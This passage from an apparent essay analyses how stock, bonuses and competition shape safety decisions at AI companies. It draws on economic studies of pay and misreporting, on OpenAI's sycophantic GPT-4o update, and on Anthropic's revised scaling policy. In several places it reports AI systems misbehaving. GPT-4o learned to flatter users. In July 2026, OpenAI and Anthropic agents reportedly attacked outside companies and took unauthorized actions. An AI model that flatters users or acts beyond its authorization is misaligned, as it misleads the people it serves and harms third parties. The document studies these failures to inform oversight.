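The threshold so far is for an employee who can choose whether the delay happens. Most employees can only argue for it. Let q be the chance that speaking up changes the decision, and c the expected personal cost of speaking up, such as a smaller bonus or a missed promotion. They pay c whether or not they succeed, so speaking up is worthwhile when

x > (dS + c/q) / (S + L)

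With a 5% chance of success and a personal cost of $20,000, c/q is $400,000, which raises the threshold from 0.67% to 3.3%. If ten colleagues speak up together and the chance of success rises to 50%, each has a threshold of about 0.9%, even if the personal cost stays the same.

In the first of these cases, an employee who owned no stock but faced the same personal cost and chance of success would have a threshold of 4%. The stockholder's threshold is lower because they have more to lose in a disaster, so stock isn't the main problem here. The lower threshold is an advantage of giving employees a stake in the company, provided the stake doesn't also raise the cost of speaking up.

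Unvested stock raises the threshold. Suppose an employee has another $1 million vesting in two months, and speaking up brings a 10% chance of being dismissed before then. The expected loss from speaking up is $100,000. If speaking up has a 5% chance of changing the decision, the threshold is 14%.

Some people give up the money anyway. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Employees also sometimes have far more than a 5% chance of success. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

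### Rewards for what companies can measure

Big decisions about releases are rare, and employees spend most of their time on smaller ones, such as whether to finish a product feature or investigate an odd test result. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that a strong reward for work an employer can measure may draw effort away from work it can't.

One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples is a builder who remodels a home. The owner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure attention to detail. If the owner offers a bonus for speed, time spent on careful work reduces the bonus and earns the builder nothing, so in the model the builder stops taking care. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. A fixed sum works because they assume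 that people will do some work without a bonus, and will divide it between tasks as the employer asks.

When careless work is harmful but not fatal to the job, the best reward for the measured task is smaller than the task's value. If employees don't mind risk, it is

reward = B₁ − kB₂

Suppose an extra hour spent preparing a launch, the measured task, is worth $100 to the company (B₁), and an extra hour spent looking for hidden flaws, the unmeasured task, is worth $80 (B₂). Each extra hour on the launch takes 0.75 hours (k) away from looking for flaws. The company should then offer B₁ − kB₂, or $40, an hour for launch work. If looking for flaws were worth more than $133 an hour, any reward for launch work would do more harm than good.

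AI companies can count revenue, users and launches, but not undiscovered flaws. A bonus for launches therefore encourages staff to launch products rather than look for flaws. Stock has a weaker version of this effect, since investors also respond to what they can see. But an employee with $5 million of stock in a $1 trillion company gains only $50 if their work adds $10 million to the company's value, so a bonus or promotion will probably do more to change their daily work. Stock matters most for the few decisions that can move the share price, and senior staff usually make those.

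Stock also has an advantage over an annual bonus, because it gives employees a reason to protect an AI company's long-term reputation. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that strong rewards for current output work better when the worker owns the business asset, because careless work then reduces the value of the worker's own property. They point to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales but managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. However, owning shares doesn't give employees a reason to prevent harm that never affects the company's value.

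Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend separating jobs, so that people whose work is easy to measure get strong incentives and people whose work is hard to measure get weaker ones. This is one argument for the proposal in *pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*. But they assume the employer wants the unmeasured work done well, which may not be true of a company when other people would suffer most of the harm from doing it badly.

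### When a catastrophe would also destroy the stock

A common objection is that nobody profits from a catastrophe. AI companies' leaders and staff would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so their stock seems unlikely to lead them to risk one.

The objection holds for large reductions in risk. If a delay cuts the chance of a catastrophe by more than the fraction it takes off the share price, everyone who keeps their shares benefits. The objection also holds for people who put a very high value on their own survival. If L is $100 million instead of $10 million, the employee's threshold falls to about 0.095%, and a delay that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points becomes worthwhile.

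But most safety decisions probably reduce the risk by much less than two-thirds of a percentage point. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Hindustan Times. Even if the risk were 10% and came entirely from one company, a single delay would have to remove a fifteenth of it to reach the employee's original threshold. Two more weeks of testing are unlikely to do that. So an employee who sincerely wants to avoid a catastrophe can still lose money, on average, by supporting the delay.

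The objection also fails when the harm falls mainly on other people. For example, a model might carry out a cyberattack that costs outsiders $1 trillion, takes 10% off the company's share price and does no other harm to its staff. An employee who holds stock would gain from a delay that costs shareholders 2% only if it cut the chance of the attack by more than 20 percentage points. Society as a whole would gain if the delay cut that chance by more than 1.8 points.

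Lawsuits could make the company pay for some of this harm. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that people may sue it over damage its models cause and that its technology could pose "existential risks" (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies invest more in checking their AI agents when they face greater liability. But a company can't pay out more than it has, so a court couldn't recover $100 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion.

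A company that guards against its own losses may still do too little to protect others. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that fears security breaches, so it uses less AI than it would without that risk. The firm may still use more than is best for society, because it ignores the losses a breach imposes on others.

A race can weaken the fear of catastrophe even when the company would suffer as much as anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-company race in which each company loses the same amount in a disaster, whichever of them causes it. That loss therefore doesn't affect a company's choice between deploying first and letting its rival do so. In the threshold, x is close to zero if a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model. Even someone who owned no stock would then have a reason to reject the delay, so a company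 that cites its competitors may be making an honest argument.

### Employees who care greatly about others

Some employees would count harm to strangers as a large part of their own loss. For them L includes much of H, and the threshold falls close to zero.

Drake Thomas's statement about giving up an entire equity stake for a 1% better chance of survival gives a rough measure of this. That trade is worthwhile only if L is more than 99 times S. For someone with $5 million in stock, L would have to be at least $495 million. Their threshold for a delay that costs 2% of the stock's value would then be at most 0.02%, almost the same as society's.

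Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. This greatly reduces what they personally gain from a higher share price, although they may still want it to rise so they can give more away. But even if a founder valued $20 billion in future donations as highly as their own money, that sum would be tiny compared with $100 trillion of harm. With d at 2%, the threshold would be 0.0004%.

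For people like this, stock can still affect the decision by distorting their estimates of x and d. In motivated reasoning, which psychologists have studied in experiments, people interpret evidence in favor of the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. Suppose a delay would really cut the risk by 0.1 points and the share price by 2%. An employee who thinks the risk reduction is a third as large and the price drop twice as large will conclude that the delay is bad for society, and colleagues will struggle to prove them wrong.

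## What studies of other industries show about pay and judgement

Staff at AI companies may support a safety delay even when they have a financial reason to oppose it, and researchers have barely measured how often they follow their financial interest. The closest evidence therefore comes from industries where economists can compare thousands of companies over many years. Much of it concerns accounting, where companies that overstate their profits sometimes have to correct the figures, so researchers can see who misreported and how those people were paid.

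### Executives' stock and false accounts

A company's profit depends partly on its managers' estimates, as well as on the cash it receives and spends. If it sells goods on credit, its managers have to estimate how many customers will never pay, and a more hopeful estimate raises this year's profit. Accountants call the gap between profit and cash flow "accruals". Large accruals can be honest, but they depend on judgement, so they give managers a chance to make a year look better than it was.

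*CEO incentives and earnings management* (Bergstresser and Philippon, 2006) tested whether chief executives with more to gain from a rise in the share price had larger accruals. It used data on US public companies from 1994 to 2000, with 4,671 annual observations of companies with less than $1 billion in assets and 4,199 of larger ones. Each chief executive's score was their gain from a 1% rise in the share price, divided by the sum of that gain, their salary and their bonus. A chief executive with $50 million in stock and $1 million in salary and bonus would gain $500,000 from the rise, for a score of 33%.

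Among the smaller companies, a quarter of the scores were below about 8% and a quarter were above about 34%. After adjusting for size, age, industry and other features, accruals were higher by about 2% of assets at companies with the higher score than at those with the lower one. That is a large difference, since accruals averaged about 9% of assets. The link was about a fifth as strong in the larger companies.

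Chief executives also exercised more options in years of unusually high accruals. The extra amount was about 0.022% of the company's value, or $220,000 at a company worth $1 billion. In a more extreme case, Xerox's chief executive exercised more than $20 million of options while the company was inflating its results. Xerox later cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2001 by $1.4 billion.

The main weakness of the study is that fast-growing companies may pay more in stock and also have large accruals for legitimate reasons. Bergstresser and Philippon adjusted for how highly investors valued each company relative to its assets, which partly reflects expected growth, but acknowledged that this might not remove the problem.

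Burns and Kedia's *The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting* (2006) looked at companies that had to restate their accounts, which is stronger evidence of misreporting. Companies were more likely to misreport when a rise in the share price would add more to the value of the chief executive's options. Burns and Kedia found no significant effect from restricted stock, other shares, long-term incentive payments, or salary and bonus. They suggested that options are different because they limit what an executive loses if someone discovers the misreporting.

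*Do Executive Stock Options Generate Incentives for Earnings Management?* (Kedia, 2003) compared 224 companies that announced restatements between January 1997 and June 2002 with companies of similar size in the same industries. The restating companies whose share prices fell sharply on the news had given their top executives about 50% more options over the previous five years than the comparison companies had. But some restatements correct honest mistakes, and the companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later charged had not granted more options than the other restating companies.

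When researchers looked only at fraud cases, the link was harder to find. *Is There a Link between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?* (Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew, 2006) compared companies that the SEC accused of fraud between 1996 and 2003 with two groups of companies it had not accused. The study measured executives' stock incentives in several ways and found no consistent evidence that they were linked to fraud. However, the SEC doesn't catch everyone, so some of the companies in the comparison groups may have committed fraud too.

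Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting*, offered a convincing explanation for these conflicting results. Most earlier researchers had measured how much executives would gain if the share price rose. But an executive with a lot of stock also has a lot to lose if misreporting is discovered. By one earlier estimate, companies lose an average of 38% of their market value when the SEC takes action against them.

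Suppose a company's shares trade at $100, false accounts would raise the price to $110, and exposure would cut it to $62. An executive with 100,000 shares could gain $1 million or lose $3.8 million. An executive with 100,000 new options at an exercise price of $100 could also gain $1 million but has no existing profit to lose, and so has a much stronger financial reason to falsify the accounts.

Armstrong and colleagues studied 20,445 annual observations of 2,446 companies from 1992 to 2009. They separately calculated what the five highest-paid executives would gain from a higher share price and from a more volatile one. Volatility makes options more valuable because the holder benefits from large rises without bearing the full loss from large falls.

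Once the researchers included both measures, only the gain from volatility reliably predicted misreporting. The chance of a restatement involving fraud or misrepresentation was about 3 percentage points higher for companies in the top tenth on this measure than for those in the bottom tenth, which is a big difference given that the average chance was 3%. The effect also appeared when they compared the same company in different years, so a permanent feature of the company is less likely to explain it. But they couldn't assign pay at random, and a change in a company's fortunes might affect both its pay and its accounts.

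### Options and risk-taking

A board may grant more options because it already wants the company to take more risks, so researchers who find that riskier companies grant more options can't tell whether the options caused the risk. Theory doesn't settle the question either, because options can affect risk-taking in both directions. They encourage risk by protecting their holders from some losses, but they also tie more of an executive's wealth to one share price, which can make a cautious person more careful.

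*How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017) uses the timing of option grants to get around this problem. Many boards set options in cycles of about two years. Under one type of plan, a chief executive might receive $2 million of options each year until the cycle ends, when the amount usually jumps. If earlier cycles began in 1990 and 1992, the next jump should come in 1994, whatever the company needs that year. Shue and Townsend checked whether companies became riskier in the years when a jump was due.

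Their second test looked at chief executives whose plans granted the same number of options each year. When share prices rise across an industry, these options become more valuable for reasons the chief executive doesn't control. Chief executives whose plans fixed the value of their options were the comparison group.

The data covered chief executives of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US companies, from 1992 to 2010. Both tests gave similar results. A 10% increase in new options made the share price 2.8% to 4.2% more volatile. Most of the added volatility came from extra borrowing, and the effect on investment was small and generally not statistically significant.

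Shue and Townsend's study is the best evidence that options change executives' decisions, because it comes closest to an experiment. It still assumes that boards don't time their option-grant cycles to match expected changes in risk. A bigger limitation for AI safety is that it measured risk to shareholders. Borrowing more makes a company's share price more volatile without making its products more dangerous. The study found some signs of a larger effect in finance and high technology, where executives may have more ways to take risks besides borrowing.

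### Ordinary staff and whistleblowing

Executives usually need help or silence from other employees to hide misconduct. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether stock options discourage those employees from speaking up. The study covers 784 shareholder lawsuits alleging misreporting at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016) reports that the comparison group was all the companies without an alleged violation in a large database of executive pay.

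Posner (2016), a writer on securities law, summarised how many options the companies granted to ordinary staff:

| Companies | Average options granted, as a share of the company |
|---|---|
| Comparison group | 1.62% |
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after it became public | 1.67% |

The rise and fall in option grants fits the idea that managers used options to buy silence. But the accused companies were already granting far more options than the comparison group before the misreporting began. If the comparison group's grants stayed fairly steady, this earlier difference accounts for more than half of the gap during the misreporting.

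Call and colleagues also compared accused companies with and without an employee whistleblower. During the misreporting, companies without a whistleblower granted options over 2.44% of their shares, compared with 1.37% at companies with one. Employees' total option holdings were also larger at companies without a whistleblower, at 6.14% of shares compared with 3.47%.

One of the researchers told the Wall Street Journal that companies "compensate you for not speaking up", but the paper itself describes the evidence as "circumstantial", because the researchers couldn't observe why any employee had stayed quiet. In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan (2016) agreed, found parts of the evidence puzzling and called for more research to rule out other explanations. For example, a company reporting false growth may grant more options simply because it seems to be doing well, and its employees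 may stay quiet because they believe the false figures.

Stock options may affect ordinary employees' business decisions as well as their willingness to speak up. *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes a study that linked increases in staff options to business decisions that make short-term results look better. Staff might, for example, offer customers overly generous credit or produce more inventory than the company needs. The researchers found no such link with the accounting estimates that executives control, which suggests that people distort the decisions closest to their own work.

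The link was stronger in companies with fewer employees and weaker in those with more independent boards. Like Call and colleagues, the researchers could compare only companies that had chosen their own pay policies. They also cautioned that options might encourage enough useful work to outweigh the harm.

Experiments can vary pay while keeping everything else the same. In *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions to Blow the Whistle*, Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) tested restricted stock, which resembles the RSUs common at AI companies. Compared with stock they could sell freely, restricted stock could make managers more likely to report wrongdoing when large rewards for whistleblowing were available. Without large rewards, it could make whistleblowing systems less effective.

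Posner notes that the SEC can pay whistleblowers who report securities violations between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects. Even at 30%, it would have to collect about $33 million for the reward to replace an employee's $10 million in unvested stock. An unsafe AI model is also not in itself a securities violation, so many employees worried about safety could not claim a reward.

In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson gave 211 people a hypothetical case of fraud in which they held stock options. The options would vest either soon or much later, and the share price was either above or below the exercise price. Among people whose options would vest soon, those with valuable options were more willing to report the fraud than those whose options were worthless. This contradicts the simple financial argument that people with valuable options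 about to vest would keep quiet to protect them. When vesting was far off, the pattern reversed.

The researchers suggest that people with valuable options wanted to stop the fraud before it damaged the company. A less flattering explanation is that some planned to sell their stock before reporting the fraud. Half of the participants who held stock options in real life said they would sell their stock if they discovered the fraud and were able to sell. Anthropic's preset sale plans would make that difficult for most of its staff. The paper is a draft under substantial revision, and it measured what people said they would do in an imaginary company, where speaking up had no real consequences for them.

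### Earnings targets and workplace injuries

Accounting studies are limited as evidence about AI safety because false accounts mainly hurt investors. Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied physical harm in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*. Stock analysts publish forecasts of each company's profit per share, and investors can punish a company severely for falling short. eBay's share price fell 22% when its results for the last quarter of 2004 missed a forecast by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

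Managers who expect to just miss an earnings forecast can ask employees to work harder or cut spending that won't affect this quarter's sales. Caskey and Ozel therefore compared companies that met or just beat their forecasts with those that missed or beat them by more than two cents a share. They matched the companies' earnings results to injury records from US workplace safety regulators for 2002 to 2011. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the negative consequences of managing to quarterly earnings* reports that the data included more than 35,000 annual records from individual workplaces owned by 868 companies.

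About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider. That is about 46 more injuries per 10,000 workers. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel found that injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in periods when a company met or just beat its forecast. These companies had also increased workloads and made unusual cuts in discretionary spending.

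High demand wouldn't explain the whole pattern. It could raise both profits and injuries, but then companies that comfortably beat their forecasts should have had high injury rates too. The study's main weakness is that it can't show what managers intended, or whether their own stock influenced them. It also left out regulated industries, where outside inspectors may limit this kind of cost-cutting.

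*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal oversight is weak and few workers belong to unions. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts may encourage safety by asking about it, but still create pressure to cut corners when a company is about to miss a forecast by a cent.

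### Who pays for the research

An executive who falsifies accounts usually knows it, but people can also reach a convenient conclusion honestly. This motivated reasoning is easiest when the evidence is ambiguous. An accountant estimating unpaid bills has some freedom to be optimistic, and so does a researcher deciding whether a strange test result is a warning sign or a quirk of the test.

Medical research has the most evidence on how a sponsor's interests can affect scientific findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a Cochrane review, which means the researchers searched systematically for all the relevant evidence and combined it. It examined comparisons between drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers and studies with other sponsors.

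Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers and found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the sponsor's product worked. If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. Standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, did not explain the difference.

Some of the gap may arise innocently, because companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work. But the review also found that written conclusions were 0.83 times as likely to agree with the results in sponsored studies as in other studies. This figure comes from six papers, and plausible values range from 0.70 to 0.98. The choice of drug can't explain why researchers describe a result more favourably than the data justify. The review can't show whether they did so deliberately,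 or whether sponsors influenced the wording.

### How far the findings apply to AI companies

The form of pay matters most for executives. The strongest evidence of misreporting concerns options whose exercise price is close to the share price, but Anthropic's options have an average exercise price far below that. OpenAI's newer grants are RSUs, and Burns and Kedia found no significant effect from restricted stock. An executive at either company who hid a serious fault would therefore risk a large fortune they already have.

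*Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?* (Efendi and colleagues, 2007) found that misstatements were much more likely when chief executives held very large amounts of stock options that were already valuable. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar link even after accounting for the incentive to take risks. People with a fortune in overvalued stock may take chances to stop its price falling.

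Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western found a stronger effect among ordinary staff at companies with fewer employees, probably because each person has more influence on the share price and colleagues notice who contributes. Anthropic has very few employees for a company worth more than $1 trillion, but a typical engineer's daily work still barely moves its share price. The finding probably applies best to the small groups that decide whether a model is ready for release.

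AI companies' employees also hold unusually large stakes. Options alone covered about 9.5% of Anthropic's shares at the time of its listing, compared with the 6.14% that ordinary staff held at the companies without whistleblowers in Call and colleagues' study. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's includes executives' options. Wealth can also make employees more willing to speak up rather than less, because someone who has already sold $10 million of stock can afford to lose their job. Studies of people with much smaller holdings can't show which effect is stronger.

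The injury findings have become more relevant to Anthropic since its stock market listing. It now has to publish quarterly results, which investors will compare with forecasts. Near the end of a quarter, its managers could face the same temptation as a factory owner to increase workloads or put off spending that brings in no immediate revenue, such as spending on safety testing. OpenAI is still private and doesn't face that quarterly pressure, although it has to impress investors whenever it raises money.

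Mission-driven staff are the hardest to compare with the people in these studies. Some employees joined an AI company mainly to make the technology safer, and a few have given up stock to speak out. They may care less about money than the average manager at a large public company. But someone who believes their employer's success is good for the world has an unselfish reason to reach the conclusion that also makes them richer, which could make motivated reasoning harder to notice. None of these studies measured how commitment to a mission changes the effect of pay.

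The medical evidence applies fairly directly to developers' system cards. Developers usually choose many of the tests, run them and write the conclusions, so they have at least as much control as a drug company has over a trial it sponsors. The 1.27 figure can't be applied to system cards, because AI researchers don't have a similar body of independent tests to compare with developers' own. The gap between results and conclusions may be a better guide, and outside readers can look for it in any system card that publishes enough data.

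The effect sizes from these studies are least useful for catastrophic risks. Misstated accounts often come to light within a few years and regulators can count injuries every year, but there is no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened. If an evaluator wrongly calls a model safe and nothing goes wrong, nobody may ever discover the mistake, so the evaluator has less reason to fear exposure than an executive who falsifies accounts. Researchers could still study more common faults by comparing companies' pre-release findings about their models with the problems users found afterwards.

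## Commercial pressure on training, testing and release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests, but the company withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged them to act on impulse. A failure like this could come from a need for revenue, fear of a competitor, employees' interest in their stock or an ordinary mistake. To tell these causes apart, outsiders need to know how the company decided to release the update, including what it measured and what it would have lost by waiting.

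### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

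The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Giving users' ratings more weight in training can reward flattery even if nobody at the company decided to. Suppose the main training signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 10% of the total score, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer scores higher whenever the ratings count for more than a third of the total.

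OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks:

- **Prepared test questions.** The model generally looked good, including on tests of its behaviour.
- **A trial with users.** A small number of people tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. The measures OpenAI uses in these trials include thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. People seemed to like the update.
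- **Safety tests.** These mostly looked for ways a malicious user could do harm. They also covered high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide.
- **Expert testers.** Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. They did not explicitly identify flattery as the problem.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance on the company's models, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

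The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, and then took their approval as a sign that it was ready. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both training and the trial.

A few testers were uneasy about the GPT‑4o update, but its metrics were good, and OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it had responded well. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

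OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for flattery and to block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when its metrics are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some models before release. Until then, it had used its tests for faults such as deception mainly to track progress, not to block launches.

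OpenAI also gave much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people enjoy flattery at first and regret it later, but it helps less when they never find out that the advice was bad, because a person who stays happy with a poor answer still counts as a success.

The most direct explanation is ordinary error. Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticised OpenAI's first explanation as thin, compared the longer one to a good engineering report after a service outage. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, so another week of testing would probably have done it little harm. Its account does not mention a competitor's launch or anyone's stock.

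Commercial incentives may still have made this error more likely. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, effort goes to work an employer can measure, and OpenAI had far better measures of whether people liked its AI model than of whether it was good for them. Popularity also brings a company users and revenue. The account of the error is also OpenAI's own, and a gap in its tests is a less embarrassing explanation than a desire for growth.

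### Advertising and time spent in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT in 2026, after the GPT-4o update, so advertising cannot explain that update, but it does give the company a stronger reason to keep people using the product. Someone on the $8 monthly subscription pays the same for 100 messages as for 1,000, and the extra messages use more of OpenAI's computing power. If ChatGPT shows an advertisement after every tenth message, a user who sends 100 messages sees 10 advertisements, and one who sends 1,000 sees 100.

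A subscription business mainly needs customers to think the service is worth renewing, while an advertising business also gains from each extra hour they spend on it, even if they would be better off spending that hour elsewhere. A model that validates people's feelings and always suggests another question could therefore earn more from advertising than one that answers briefly and stops.

OpenAI's introduction of advertising is evidence of a revenue incentive, but not evidence that the company has changed its models in response. The incentive would affect alignment only if it changed what OpenAI rewards in training or which models it releases. OpenAI's user trials already included usage patterns in 2025, so this could happen without a new measurement. Better evidence would be an internal target for time spent in ChatGPT, or a decision to override testers' objections and release a model that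 kept people talking.

### Time for testing

More testing of GPT-4o would have helped only if OpenAI had known what to look for. In other cases, the concern is that companies don't allow enough time for the tests they already have. AI researchers and other experts told CNBC in May 2025 that companies were taking shortcuts and skipping rigorous testing because they put profits first (*Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk*). One of them, James White of CalypsoAI, a security company that audits models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and others, said newer models were more capable but also easier to trick into causing harm.

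Auditors like White see many companies' models, but they sell testing, so they benefit when people think companies need more of it. The experts' claim was general, and it would be much stronger with a case in which a safety team asked for a certain number of weeks of testing and executives gave it fewer. Even then, the executives might have shortened the tests to beat a rival, not because the company needed the revenue.

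Anthropic has given its testers more time in at least two cases. In early 2025, its safety team warned days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model might give dangerously detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Dario Amodei told staff to take as long as they needed to assess the risk, according to Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, a Swedish article that cites Bloomberg. The model turned out to be less risky than they had feared. Testers are in a difficult position in cases like this because a false alarm can cost the company sales, and nobody may ever see the harm that a correct warning prevents.

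Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Dario Amodei decided to continue safety testing instead of releasing it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. TIME's owner, Marc Benioff, runs Salesforce, which has invested in Anthropic, but the sequence of events is not in doubt.

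Amodei told TIME that the decision to delay was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". It is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders would give up a large commercial opportunity for safety when the company was small, but weaker evidence about Anthropic in 2026, which has public shareholders and very large commitments to suppliers. The episode also shows why competition is difficult for a cautious developer, since Anthropic lost business by waiting and the public got a powerful chatbot that year anyway.

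OpenAI went ahead with GPT-4o in 2025 despite its testers' unease, but in September 2026 it stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU. Stopping the rollout is consistent with OpenAI's promise to let behaviour block a launch. However, the researchers' concerns were more specific than a feeling that something was off, and they came two months after OpenAI's agents had hacked another company. Stopping a popular model over a vague worry, without outside scrutiny, would be a harder test of the promise.

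### Anthropic's revised scaling policy

A company can try to protect safety decisions from commercial pressure by making them in advance. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that require stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic's models were at ASL-2 at the time. The company promised not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough safeguards, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, hoped this would push competitors to make similar promises. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published comparable policies.

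Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, this meant that before training an ASL-3 model, the company was supposed to describe both the abilities that would require ASL-4 and "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model is getting close to them.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to its release of Claude Opus 4 because the model might help novices make biological weapons. By then, its policy described in general terms the abilities that would require ASL-4, but did not include the detailed warning tests promised in the 2023 version. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic's main list of revisions omitted the removal of this promise, although a marked-up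 document linked from the same page showed it.

A company can more easily set a strict limit before it has a product to sell. Suppose it writes its ASL-4 tests after training a model that would fail a strict version of them. The people writing the tests then know that the strict version would delay a launch, and any stock they own gives them a reason to prefer a more lenient one, though they may sincerely believe the lenient test is better science.

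Obsolete shows that Anthropic weakened its promise, but not that it did so for revenue. The revision Anthropic pointed to came seven months before the release of Opus 4, and the company may have found that it could not design good tests for abilities no model yet had. Anthropic also applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, before it had determined that Opus 4 needed them. A company that only wanted to sell the model quickly could have waited for firmer evidence before adding them. The case is better evidence that voluntary policies are weak because the company that makes a promise can also rewrite it.

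### Pauses after the July 2026 incidents

Competition creates pressure even when nobody at a company cares about getting rich. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies would each gain $10 billion if both slowed down and $7 billion if neither did. If only one slows, it gains $4 billion and its rival gains $14 billion. Each company then gains more by continuing, whatever the other does, so both end up with $7 billion instead of $10 billion.

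Both OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless slowed some work after their agents attacked outside companies in July 2026. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said on a podcast that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

Anthropic paused some training too. It moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Researchers who normally worked on the first stage of training took on security work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work, a requirement that is harder to ignore than a promise to be careful. The product engineers made up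 only about 3% of the 5,300 staff Anthropic had when it listed, but stopping new features has a direct commercial cost.

These pauses show that companies do not always put revenue or competition first. But they followed serious and embarrassing failures, when continuing as usual might have frightened customers and brought in regulators. Axios noted that neither company was stopping development. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions. In the example above, a company that could check whether its rival had slowed down, and respond if it hadn't, would have much less reason to continue.

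### OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had work to do on safety and alignment (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He called it an "ill-advised moment" for a listing. In the same interview, he said people in the industry could not let egos or profit incentives get in the way of reducing the risk (The Indian Express, 2026, *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*).

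Staying private spares OpenAI the pressure to meet quarterly forecasts, but the decision did not postpone any model.

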